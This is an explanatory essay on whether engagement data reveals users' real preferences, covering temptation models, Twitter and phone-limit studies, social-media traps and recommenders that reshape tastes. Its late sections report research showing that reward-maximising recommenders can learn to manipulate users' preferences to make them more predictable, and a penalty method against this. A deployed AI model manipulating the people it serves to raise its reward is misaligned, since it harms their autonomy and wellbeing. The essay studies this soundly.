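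The number of options on a page matters too. In an extension of the model, a person picks her next video from several thumbnails, any of which may catch system 1. If each has a 20 per cent chance, at least one of five will do so about 67 per cent of the time. With more thumbnails, her reflective side has better options but gets to choose less often, so the number that maximises use tends to be higher than the number that is best for her. But Kleinberg and colleagues also construct a case where having more options makes her better off and leads her to watch less, because the risk of getting hooked makes her choosier about staying.

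The best feed may still be tempting. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, model which item a person picks rather than how long she stays. Each item has an "enrichment", or what she gets from it, and a "temptation", and she picks the item with the highest weighted average of the two. One of the three researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight.

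Suppose the woman chooses what to watch by giving enrichment 40 per cent of the weight and temptation 60 per cent. A lesson with an enrichment of 5 and a temptation of 1 scores 2.6, while a rival app full of quarrels, with an enrichment of 1 and a temptation of 6, scores 4. If her app offers only the lesson, she goes to the rival and gets an enrichment of 1. A livelier workshop clip with an enrichment of 3 and a temptation of 5 scores 4.2, so she watches it and gets an enrichment of 3. But if she would otherwise do something better for her than watching any clip, such as revising for an exam the next day, the best recommendation may be one that doesn't tempt her at all.

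### Does impulsive enjoyment count?

Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the person's "actual" preferences, and their measure of benefit leaves out whatever system 1 enjoys. One could object that this decides the main question in advance. The woman may have enjoyed the last four quarrels, even if the part of her that makes plans would have skipped them.

Cowen (1991), in *Self-Constraint versus Self-Liberation*, argues that there is no obvious reason to want the rule-making self to win. Impulsive selves are responsible for "much of the fun we have", and a person who always overrules her impulsive self may become rigid and frustrated. Cowen's example is Immanuel Kant, who timed his days to the minute and regulated his evening walk to avoid sweating or breathing through his mouth. An impulsive self can also make commitments. During the Second World War, some Americans who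 heard a radio appeal for war bonds telephoned at once because they wanted to commit themselves before they had second thoughts. So a person's choice to bind herself doesn't prove that the self making that choice knows better.

In *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023) consider several rules for choosing between a person's selves at different times, such as siding with the present self, the earliest self or the majority, and find them all arbitrary. They quote the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who observes that an impulsive act may be among the best experiences of a person's life, even if she would have decided against it beforehand and regrets it afterwards.

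Kleinberg and colleagues can reply that their model allows for fun. If the woman is glad on reflection that the app makes her laugh, the laughter is part of $v$, and they say explicitly that an appeal to system 1 need not make a person worse off. They leave out only the pleasure of items she views after the point where, on reflection, she would have stopped.

Suppose we add that pleasure back, and each extra item gives her pleasure worth 0.5, against the 1 she would get from doing something else. Her benefit is then 3 instead of 1 at $p = 0.8$, and 2.5 instead of 0 at $p = 5/6$. Making the app harder to put down still reduces her benefit from the original 5, but maximising use no longer takes all of it away. If system 2 still ignores the pleasure when deciding whether to open the app, she will quit at the same point as before, while the app is still doing her some good. That would be an example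 of the excessive discipline Cowen worries about. If the pleasure of an extra item were worth more than 1, the host would be right to refill the bowl. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much the enjoyment of a clip she no longer wants is worth compared with an early night or whatever else she gives up for it.

Economists have another possible reply. They often judge a person's choices over time by the preferences she has at the start, which critics call unfair to her later selves. Caliendo and Findley (2014), in *Commitment and Welfare*, show that if she has enough separate occasions to decide, this standard can agree with a Pareto criterion, which doesn't allow any of her selves to lose out to benefit the others. In some applications, three occasions are enough. Presumably each self gives up something at its own turn and gains from the restraint of the rest. This supports siding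 with the planner when the selves are the same person on successive days, but it is less clear that it helps when one of the two is an impulse that lasts a few seconds.

### Foresight and independent items

The conclusion that a visitor's benefit can't fall below zero depends on her knowing $p$. If she thinks $p$ is 0.8 when it is really 0.9, she opens the app expecting to gain 1, views 19 items instead of 14, and loses 4. If she doesn't learn from this, she'll do the same tomorrow.

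People seem to predict their use quite well. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports the experiment behind the policy brief. American adults predicted how much they would use a set of popular apps over the next three weeks, and the control group underestimated its use by 6.1 minutes a day, or about 4 per cent. If the woman made the same error about her sessions, she would put up with a feed that held her for 15.6 items and would lose about 0.6 each time, so the floor would be slightly below zero. But the researchers had reminded people of their recent use before asking for predictions, and someone picking up her phone at nine in the evening gets no such reminder.

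The experiment also found that people paid to cut back kept using the apps less for weeks after the payments ended. Kleinberg and colleagues leave out such habits by treating $p$ as a property of the content, although in practice it probably depends on how much the viewer watched last week.

They also assume that each item is an independent draw from the same pool, so the tenth quarrel is as likely to hook her as the first. They argue that sessions are short compared with the stock of content, so the pool hardly changes while she watches. That seems reasonable for a fixed feed, but many apps choose what comes next based on what she has just finished, which could make $p$ rise during a session. She might equally get bored, and either change would make the formulas give the wrong averages. Session length would still be ambiguous, as long as people sometimes stay because they are interested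 and sometimes because they are stuck. The results are similar in another version of the model, where her interest fades steadily instead of ending at a random moment.

### What it costs to steer the feed

In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the woman can only use the feed as it is or stop using it. She might instead try to change it by skipping quarrels until the app offers her something else. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out when this is worth the effort.

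Suppose the app can offer quarrels or lessons. Everyone watches quarrels for longer, but some people benefit more from lessons and others from quarrels. System 2 determines whether a user starts watching, and system 1 determines how long she continues. The algorithm is designed to maximise viewing time. It estimates which kind of person she is and revises that estimate each time she accepts or refuses an offer.

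Even if the algorithm has identified her as someone who loves lessons, it does best by offering her quarrels if she accepts every one, because they hold her for longer. If quarrels hold her twice as long as lessons do, she has to refuse more than half of them before lessons become the better offer for the algorithm.

Whether she loses anything by this depends on the other users. If enough of them are like her, the algorithm predicts that users will refuse quarrels and offers lessons first. Otherwise it offers quarrels first, and she has to turn down something she would have enjoyed. Suppose a bout of lessons is worth 10 to her and a bout of quarrels 8. If she always accepts, she gets 8 each time. If she refuses the first quarrel, she gets nothing for that bout, but people who prefer quarrels never refuse them, so the algorithm infers that she prefers lessons and offers them from then on.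 She is 8 behind after the first bout and catches up by 2 with each later one, so she breaks even on the fifth.

Shirali's main result is a general version of this sum. Let $r_b$ be the worth of the item she gets more from and $r_a$ the worth of the tempting one. If she counts each future bout at a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before, her effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$ bouts. When the other users' behaviour makes the tempting item the default, she steers the algorithm only if

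$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}$$

In the example the right-hand side is 10/(10 − 8), or 5. A user who looks more than 5 bouts ahead takes a fixed loss and then gets what she wants. Otherwise she accepts every quarrel and loses 2 on each bout for as long as she uses the app. The required horizon gets longer as the two options get closer in value. If quarrels were worth 9.5 to her, she would have to look more than 20 bouts ahead, although she would also have less to gain.

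Refusals like this also make it harder to infer what people want. The woman would have got 8 from the quarrel and refused it only to influence what came next, but an observer using the usual reading of revealed preference would conclude that she would rather have nothing. Shirali cites laboratory and online experiments in which people adjusted their behaviour in this way.

A platform can make steering easier by adding a button for showing disinterest that takes a little effort to use. Suppose pressing it lowers her payoff by 1 and quarrels hold her twice as long as lessons. She can then accept nearly half the quarrels she is offered and press the button each time, signaling what she wants without giving up all the enjoyment. The horizon she needs falls from 5 bouts to 3.5. The button works because pressing it takes effort, which people who are happy with quarrels have no reason to make, so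 a press is informative.

Shirali assumes that users know what each kind of item is worth to them and that the algorithm knows how each kind of user behaves. With real data, an algorithm would probably need many refusals to learn what it learns from one in the model, and users would have to give up more to steer it. The model also assumes that system 2 makes a decision before every bout. On an app that starts the next clip automatically, the woman may have watched several quarrels before she gets a chance to refuse one.

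## How far do clicks depart from people's own judgements in practice?

The two-system model explains how the woman could watch more quarrels and benefit less, but not how often this happens or how much people lose by it. To find out, researchers need evidence of what people want other than their clicks. Some have asked people directly, and others have looked at what people do when they plan ahead or when real money is at stake.

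### Twitter's feed in February 2023

In 2023 Twitter ranked tweets by predicting about ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet or linger on it for two minutes. Users could switch to a chronological feed of the newest tweets from accounts they followed. In Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so on the usual reading of revealed preference they preferred it. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared this preference with what users said they wanted.

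The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users through a crowd-working site. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed and hid them during collection. They also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Each participant then saw both sets in shuffled order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether she wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. The comparison mainly tests the condition that people's choices follow their preferences, because the ranking had learned from what users did.

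On average, people liked the tweets chosen by the algorithm slightly more than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. A standard deviation here measures how much the answers varied in the chronological feed. They liked the algorithm's political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations, so it presumably did a little better than chronological order on everything else. Its political tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations, and left readers angrier, by 0.37. Across all tweets, the ranked feed made people both happier and angrier. The researchers had expected it to make them happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings on whether users come back.

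Neither difference in what people wanted to see is large. The study also compares feeds rather than individual clicks, so someone who disliked a tweet the algorithm picked might have clicked it against her own judgement, or the algorithm might have wrongly predicted that she would click it. Only the first would be evidence against clicks as a guide to preference.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. They scored each of a person's roughly twenty tweets 1 if she wanted more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't, then kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. This feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents. Attacks on her own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

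The shift towards the reader's own side may be avoidable. Many tweets tied because there were only three possible scores, and when the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without that shift. A platform could also choose from far more than twenty tweets, and might find civil ones from the other side. The feed was only simulated, so the study can't show whether people would have kept using it. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the algorithm had influenced even their chronological feeds by helping them find accounts to follow.

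### Limits people set on themselves

People can tell a survey that they would like fewer angry tweets without doing anything about it. The phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues tests the same condition as the Twitter study, but people's wishes counted only if they acted on them. It compares what people do in the moment with what they arrange a day ahead.

In 2020 about 2,000 American adults installed an Android app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day. When the time ran out, the phone closed the app, and most people couldn't override this immediately. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78 per cent set limits that restricted their use and kept those limits into the final weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent.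 On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the limit feature for three weeks. Someone whose choices always followed her preferences would have no reason to pay for it, because she could stop using an app when she wanted to.

The researchers offered another random group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group cut back by 56 minutes a day. After the payments ended, they still used 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks and 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks after that, so any excess use today also increases later use through habit.

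To estimate the long-run effect, Allcott and colleagues fitted a model. In a simplified version, where people ignore how today's use affects tomorrow's, daily use in a three-week period $t$ is

$$x_t = \frac{\xi + \gamma + \zeta s_t - p_t}{b} \qquad\qquad s_{t+1} = \rho\,(s_t + x_t)$$

Here $\gamma$ is temptation, the pull that people feel in the moment but wouldn't endorse in advance. The price of an hour's use is $p_t$, and $s_t$ is the stock of habit from earlier periods, and a share $\rho$ of it carries over to the next period. The other letters are constants: $\xi$ is the general appeal of the apps, $\zeta$ is the strength of habit, and $b$ is how quickly further use loses its appeal.

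A price of $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes a day, and the limits reduced it by 22. If the limits removed all temptation, temptation acts like a subsidy of about 2.50 × 22/56, or $0.98 an hour. The slow recovery after the payments implies that $\rho$ is about 0.29 and that, in the long run, each extra minute of use adds about 0.48 of a minute through habit. The 22 minutes then grow to 22/(1 − 0.48), or about 42. The full model, which allows people to take some account of their habits, attributes 48 minutes a day to temptation, or 31 per cent of all use of these apps.

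People vary a lot around this average. In an update, Allcott and colleagues report that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of people and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

The estimated loss from the unwanted third of use is fairly small, at $4.62 per person over three weeks, because in the simplified model each unwanted hour is worth at most about a dollar less than the time it takes. Allcott and colleagues put the total at about $20 billion a year for American users, while estimates of the value people get from a single platform run from $50 billion to over $300 billion. The group with the payments reported slightly higher well-being, by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because they could concentrate better. Their happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression didn't change significantly.

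These estimates come from volunteers with an average age of 34, in the first months of the pandemic and before short videos had spread across the platforms. Reweighting the sample to resemble American adults raises the estimated effect of self-control problems. But the surveys guided people in setting limits that matched their own ideal use, and the researchers think the limit-setting feature would have had less effect on its own.

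### Platforms that users wish nobody had

People can also use a product that leaves them worse off even when their self-control hasn't lapsed. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) studied this with more than 1,000 American college students, some of whom used TikTok or Instagram and some of whom had no account. With real money at stake, they asked how much a student would need to be paid to deactivate her account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. They then asked how much she would need if the other participating students at her university deactivated too. Finally, they asked whether she would want to be paid for a deactivation that covered all of them, herself included, or would pay to make it happen.

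The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026) gives the figures from the published version of the study. Users wanted an average of $55 to leave TikTok on their own and $39 to leave when the others had left. But they would pay $24 for everyone on campus to lose access. If a campus without TikTok counts as zero, these averages imply the following values for a typical user.

| | Other students use TikTok | Other students don't |
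|---|---|---|
| She uses it | −$24 | $39 |
| She doesn't use it | −$79 | $0 |

Using TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24 to her, and leaving on her own would be $55 worse, or −$79.

She is better off using TikTok by $55 if the others use it and by $39 if they don't. The same is true of everyone else, so, as in the prisoner's dilemma, they all use it and each ends up at −$24, although they would all be at zero if nobody had it. Even if she understands this and has perfect self-control, opening the app is still the right decision for her.

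Her log therefore reveals that she prefers using TikTok to being the only person without it. But an observer can't conclude that she is better off because TikTok exists, since she never had the option of a campus without it. The relevant condition is that the observer knows what the options were.

When the researchers asked students why they used a platform they would rather not have, the most common answer was fear of missing out. UNSW's *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (2026) describes how this fear can draw in people who dislike a platform, once influential users have joined and the social consequences of staying away become too great. It quotes a comparison with parties that people don't want to attend but feel they must when others are going.

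Students might instead have been expressing a general dislike of technology companies, or of other people staring at their phones. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with map apps. Students still placed a positive value on those when asked about removing them for everyone, so the wording of the question alone doesn't seem to produce the result. Students may also not have believed in the mass deactivation, which would happen only if two-thirds of the students at their university signed up. On average, they gave the Instagram deactivation a 45 per cent chance of happening. Those who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on the platform's existence, so disbelief probably caused the experiment to understate the trap.

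The averages don't apply to every user. In the 2023 version, 64 per cent of active TikTok users and 48 per cent of active Instagram users were worse off because the platform existed. The participants were also all college students, whose social lives may depend on these apps more than other people's.

### Quick choices

In *Automating Automaticity* (2023), Agan, Davenport and colleagues argue that people show more bias when they choose quickly and intuitively, so an algorithm that learns from quick reactions will reproduce more bias than one that learns from considered choices. Milli and colleagues describe evidence that ranking Facebook content by engagement increased people's exposure to their own racial or religious group, whereas ranking by stated preferences reduced it. If that is right, quick clicks fail the condition that choices follow preferences, and do so in a consistent direction,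 so pooling more users wouldn't correct the problem.

Ranking can also enlarge a small bias. Suppose someone wants to see equal numbers of posts from friends inside and outside her own group, but when she is in a hurry she opens 11 per cent of the posts from inside it and 10 per cent of those from outside. A system that sorts posts by these probabilities alone will place every post from inside her group above every post from outside it, and on a long feed she might never reach the posts from outside.

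The Twitter results complicate the argument, because on Twitter the stated-preference ranking reduced exposure to the other political side. Milli and colleagues suggest that political favouritism is partly deliberate. Many people would be embarrassed to learn that they skip posts by friends of another race, but few would be if they skipped posts by supporters of the other party. Slowing people down may therefore remove only the biases they don't endorse. The two studies used different platforms and methods, though, so this explanation is tentative.

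*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) also compared quick reactions with slower judgements, among 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. Each participant had a minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts in a mock news feed and react instinctively. Half the posts came from low-quality sources, such as conspiracy sites and highly partisan pages. Participants also divided ten coins among eight similar posts, according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but didn't engage with those sources any more than with low-quality ones.

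Some of this gap may come from the tasks themselves. Reactions were unlimited, while coins were scarce, so someone with a mild interest in everything could react to all eight posts and still give most of her coins to the science ones. The researchers left out the four people who showed no gap, because they wanted to interview people about how they explained the gap. We therefore can't tell from the study how common it is.

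In the interviews, participants arranged posts from a set of 15 for an imaginary user, such as an undecided 18-year-old. Their feeds resembled a ranking by engagement less than random orderings did. The feeds mixed left-wing and right-wing sources about as much as the engagement ranking, which is more encouraging than the Twitter simulation. But the researchers had balanced the 15 posts in advance, and people may choose more varied posts for a stranger than for themselves.

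Four of the 20 produced something close to an engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, one of them reasoning that a company's goal is to keep people on the site. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but didn't know which sources were reliable, and ended up favouring attention-grabbing posts. Although these two took their time, their choices were a poor guide to what they valued because they lacked correct beliefs about the options.

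### What people say about feeds in general

In a 2026 poll of Americans, 46 per cent preferred chronological feeds and 26 per cent preferred algorithmic ones, according to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*. Among the heaviest users, 44 per cent preferred algorithmic feeds and 38 per cent preferred chronological ones. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) reports that preference for chronological order depends strongly on age.

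Heavy users may spend more time on social media because the algorithm suits them, or they may have got used to it, or they may be younger. They click far more than other people, so a platform that counts each click equally will learn mostly from the people who are happiest with its ranking, and little from the larger group who would rather see the newest posts first.

Respondents to the poll judged a kind of feed in the abstract, so it doesn't directly test any of the conditions for inferring a preference from a click. Preferring one kind of feed also doesn't mean disliking the other. In another poll, YouGov's *Social Media Preferences*, 76 per cent rated chronological display as good for a platform to have, and 48 per cent said the same of display by an algorithm.

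### The case for clicks

Much of this evidence is self-reported, and there are good reasons to doubt it. People like to appear thoughtful, and giving coins to a science post is an easy way to do so. For this reason, Kim and colleagues had participants design feeds for imaginary users, so that they wouldn't be judging their own habits. Answering questions about twenty tweets in a row is also tiring. Milli and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks, but couldn't rule out that some of the others stopped paying attention.

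People may also repeat an opinion they have heard about algorithms without consulting their own experience. Poll respondents favoured chronological feeds by a wide margin, but Twitter users who judged shuffled tweets one at a time slightly preferred the algorithm's selection. The poll came three years after the Twitter study and covered a different population, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people can dislike the idea of an algorithm more than they dislike what it shows them.

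People also keep using what they criticise. In YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), 30 per cent of American adult citizens said that social media had affected their own lives negatively, and 35 per cent said positively. In YouGov's *Technology Usage* (2026), 84 per cent said they used social media often or sometimes. If both polls are accurate, at least 14 per cent of adults use it at least sometimes and think it has been bad for them. Their continued use doesn't show that their complaints are insincere, since the students who would pay to be rid of TikTok also keep using it. But a defender of clicks could plausibly say that some of these adults have weighed the benefits against the harms, and that their behaviour is a better record of the result than their complaints.

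Self-flattery also explains less of the difference between people's answers and their clicks than one might expect. If Twitter users had mainly wanted to look good, we would expect them to have rejected tweets that abused their political opponents, but the feed built from their answers contained about as much of that abuse as Twitter's own feed. Even where surveys are unreliable, clicks are no more accurate as a result. Someone may overstate her interest in joinery and also watch more quarrels than she wants to.

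The phone experiment is the hardest evidence for a defender of clicks to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on believing what people say. Setting a limit is behaviour too, and so is giving up money to keep it. Someone who allows herself thirty minutes of Instagram and then tries to stay for an hour has made two conflicting choices. Her click log contains only the second, and a defender would need a reason for preferring it to the first.

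## What if recommendations change the preferences they are meant to reveal?

Clicks and self-imposed limits can point to different preferences on the same evening. Either can also be out of date a few months later, partly because of what the app has shown the person in between. Suppose quarrels made up half of the woman's feed in March and almost nine-tenths by mid-May, and she finished most of them. At least three things could have happened.

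The app may have narrowed what she sees. She likes lessons as much as she did in March, but she now gets one or two an evening.

It may instead have changed what she likes. After two months she recognises the regulars and the running jokes, so she finds quarrels funnier than she used to, and a man sharpening a chisel now seems slow to her. A preference shift is a change in what a person prefers caused by what a system shows her.

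Or she may be trying to steer the app's recommendations. She watched several woodworking lessons in March while she built a chair for her nephew. Now she swipes those lessons away, even some she would enjoy, because she doesn't want the app to classify her as a carpenter.

A random sample of clips would help separate these explanations. If the app added ten randomly chosen lessons to her feed and she finished as many as in March, her taste has probably not changed and the feed has narrowed. If she finished fewer, she may have lost interest or she may be steering, and the sample can't show which. Finding out would require changing what she believes the app records, for instance by letting her watch in a private mode that doesn't affect her feed.

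### From recommendation to retraining

The app ranks clips with its current model and shows a user the top ones. She responds only to those clips, and watching them may change what she enjoys. Engineers then retrain the model on her logged responses, usually as if her tastes had stayed fixed, and the new model picks the next clips.

Even a small difference can grow quickly this way. Suppose the feed starts with equal numbers of quarrels and lessons, and she finishes 60 per cent of the quarrels and 50 per cent of the lessons. Each week the app retrains and sets the share of quarrels in the feed to match their share of the clips she finished. The ratio of quarrels to lessons then rises by a factor of 60/50, or 1.2, every week. After ten weeks it is $1.2^{10}$, or about 6.2 to 1, and quarrels fill 86 per cent of the feed although her tastes haven't changed.

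Suppose that watching quarrels also makes her like them more, so that the share she finishes rises by one percentage point a week. After ten weeks quarrels fill 93 per cent of the feed. The two cases would be hard to tell apart from the clips she finished. They can be separated with a record of what was on her screen, because the share of quarrels she finishes stays at 60 per cent in the first case and rises to 69 per cent in the second. Correcting for exposure in this way can detect the change, but it gives no reason to serve the tastes she has in May rather than those she had in March.

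Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) study this loop mathematically in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*. Their algorithm assumes that tastes are fixed, while users' tastes drift towards whatever it recommends. In this model, the algorithm still learns what the population prefers under some conditions. But the more it favours items that already look good over items it knows little about, the more it can push users' tastes towards extremes. As evidence about real people, they cite a 2014 study of a film recommender by Nguyen and colleagues, in which the recommendations users received narrowed over time. The users who followed the recommendations had a good experience, so people don't necessarily feel narrowing as a loss.

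### Displayed ratings

Some recommenders show a predicted rating next to each item, which can affect the rating a person later gives. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested this in three laboratory experiments, reported in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013). In the first two, participants saw a system's rating for a television programme, watched the programme, and rated it straight afterwards. Their ratings moved towards the displayed one, even when the researchers had made it too high or too low. Psychologists call this anchoring. The effect depended on how reliable people thought the system was, which suggests that they treated the number as information about the programme.

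Anchoring can make a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose the woman would give a film two stars unprompted, but the app shows her a prediction of four. If seeing that prediction moves her rating three-tenths of the way to four, she gives 2.6 stars. The prediction was off by two stars, but the log records an error of only 1.4. The app also uses the 2.6 to estimate other people's tastes, so Ben's predicted rating may go up because of the prediction the app showed her.

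A rating can't show whether a viewer enjoyed the film more or only rated it more generously. Other research suggests that liking itself can change. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews experiments in which people who had chosen between two things came to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less. This happened most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain, as they probably are in most choices between two clips a person has never seen. A choice is usually taken as evidence of an existing preference, but in these cases it helped create the preference.

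### Accurate predictions and bored listeners

If a recommender influences tastes, it can predict them very well and still serve people badly. Samsun Knight, who studies marketing at the University of Toronto, published a theoretical model of this in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026. The model's central assumption, which Knight explains in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, is that enjoyment of a style first rises with familiarity and then falls.

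A listener might rate a new style of music 3 out of 10 on first hearing and 8 by the tenth, while her favourite genre has slipped from 8 to 5 through overplaying and is still slipping. A one-evening test would favour the old genre by 5 to 3. Even a platform that understood perfectly how familiarity changes taste would wrongly choose the old genre if it judged each experiment too soon. Knight points out that platforms' tests usually run for weeks or months, while tastes in music develop over years, and imagines an algorithm in 1978 that tries early hip-hop on disco listeners and drops it because few respond.

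A second mistake comes from treating engagement as a fixed property of the music. If a platform plays one genre heavily, people tire of it quickly. The platform learns to expect this and switches them to another familiar genre, which they tire of in the same way. Its forecasts of boredom are correct because its own playlists cause the boredom. Knight calls this a self-confirming equilibrium, in which the platform's beliefs fit everything it observes as long as it keeps recommending in the same way. Those beliefs would also score well on a held-out test.

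In this model, a moderate amount of prediction error can make listeners better off, because mistakes give them a break from overplayed music and time to come to like unfamiliar music. Too much error makes them worse off. Salvador (2026) stresses in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* that no real listeners took part. A platform could also add variety on purpose instead of relying on mistakes. Salvador also describes live tests in which Spotify used a system meant to take podcast listeners beyond their habits, and discovery of new shows rose by up to 14.3 per cent. People evidently try unfamiliar things when a platform offers them, but the tests didn't measure whether they became less bored.

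### People who perform for the algorithm

The best evidence that people steer their recommendations comes from an experiment with a music player. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, analysed the behaviour of 657 people who each listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. The player chose songs at random regardless of what listeners did, so any difference between groups had to come from what the researchers told each group.

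Before the second session, one group learned that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and another that it would pay more attention to listening time. The first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average and the second 6.4. Nobody had mentioned likes to the second group, yet its members used them less than a group that got no information. The second group seems to have concluded that the buttons no longer mattered.

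The researchers had also told half the participants at the start that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general population's taste in music. Those expecting recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skipped three more songs within the first five seconds, and spent less time on each song. They were probably hurrying through the music to give the algorithm more to learn from, but an engineer who measured enjoyment by listening time would conclude that they liked the music less.

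When asked about their own apps, participants described much the same behaviour. One, who loved punk and wanted more of it, had given a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated. Others withheld likes from songs they enjoyed, kept several accounts, or switched to private browsing. About 47 per cent reported steering their recommendations in some way, but this figure is rough because Cen and colleagues used ChatGPT to sort the answers, and its totals varied a good deal between runs.

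The experiment shows that people change their behaviour when someone explains how an algorithm learns. On real apps they have to guess, and wrong guesses would make their behaviour even harder to interpret. In theory, a user who steers her recommendations may also have to refuse things she likes for several evenings. The data a company collects under one algorithm may therefore not apply to another. If likes rise after an update, users may be happier, or they may be working harder to correct a feed that has got worse.

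### Why predictable users score higher

So far the recommender has changed people only as a side effect, but it could also come to change them because doing so raises its score. Ashton and Franklin's *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) credits Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* with the point that a system that has to predict what its users will do can do better by making them more predictable.

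Suppose that with the woman's present tastes, the best the app can do is a 60 per cent chance that she finishes each clip. It could instead show her five extreme quarrels, which she finishes only 30 per cent of the time, but which leave her so absorbed in the genre that she finishes 90 per cent of the quarrels that follow. Over $H$ clips the expected numbers of finished clips are

$$0.6H \qquad \text{and} \qquad 5 \times 0.3 + 0.9\,(H - 5) = 0.9H - 3$$

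The second is larger once $H$ passes 10. Over a hundred clips, it gives 87 finished clips, while the first gives 60. A system trained by trial and error to maximise the total would tend to settle on the extreme quarrels because that sequence earns more reward, even if the system had no representation of her preferences and no aim of changing them.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove a general version for a person with two possible sets of preferences, where a particular action permanently changes her preferences from the first set to the second. If the system can get a higher long-run average reward after the change than it ever could before, then over a long enough period every optimal strategy causes the change.

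A one-step predictor, which considers only the next clip, would compare 60 per cent with 30 and never show the extreme quarrels. It doesn't accept a loss now for a gain later, so it has less incentive to change her. It can still cause drift, as in the ten-week example, where the app repeated what had worked the week before without planning ahead. It is also prone to clickbait, which gets the next click but loses the user's trust. A system that looks further ahead can take that loss into account, and Carroll and colleagues mention that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. So neither a short horizon nor a long one is safe in general.

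Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, wrote that most important recommenders in use were still short-sighted in this sense. If so, much of the drift in people's preferences up to then was probably a by-product of greedy ranking, and companies that adopt long-run optimisation may be adding another cause.

### Estimating a shift before it happens

Before releasing a new recommender, an engineer might want to know how it would change people's preferences. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose training a model on records of what people saw and what they chose. The model estimates a person's current preferences from her history, predicts her next choice, adds that choice to the history and repeats. If the new recommender chooses the options at each step, the model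 forecasts how her preferences would change.

The forecast still needs a standard for judging which shifts are bad. The proposal is to name a few paths that seem fairly safe and penalise departures from them. One such path is for preferences to stay as they were at the start, $u_0$. Another is the path they would take if she saw random items, $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$, as a stand-in for having no recommender. If $x_t$ is the vector of the item she picks at step $t$ and $u_t$ her actual preferences by then, the system maximises the expected value of

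$$\sum_t \left( x_t^\top u_t + \nu_1\, x_t^\top u_0 + \nu_2\, x_t^\top u_t^{\text{rnd}} \right)$$

The first term is ordinary engagement. The other two, weighted by $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$, score the same item by her initial preferences and by the preferences she would have had with the random feed. A recommender that changes her preferences to match what it offers does well on the first term and badly on the other two.

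All the results come from simulated users, because nobody can check an estimate against a real person's true preferences. The simulated users chose less randomly when they had certain tastes, so a recommender could gain engagement by shifting their preferences toward those tastes. The table gives average totals over ten steps, and the penalised version weights all three terms equally.

| Recommender | Engagement | By initial preferences | By random-feed preferences |
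|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run system got the most engagement by showing people things that they would, on balance, have disliked before it changed their preferences. The one-step system shifted their preferences in the same direction, but less. The penalty removed most of the problem but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent. It worked nearly as well when the researchers trained the recommender on the learned model of users instead of on the simulated users.

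The researchers built the simulation to reward manipulation, so it can't show how often real recommenders manipulate anyone. The method also needs an accurate enough choice model, which is hard to get. And the penalty applies even when a change is good. If the woman came to love joinery because the app introduced it gradually, her new taste would depart from both safe paths, and the system would be penalized. A feed of random videos is also an odd way to represent how a person's tastes develop when left alone.

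### Which of her preferences should count?

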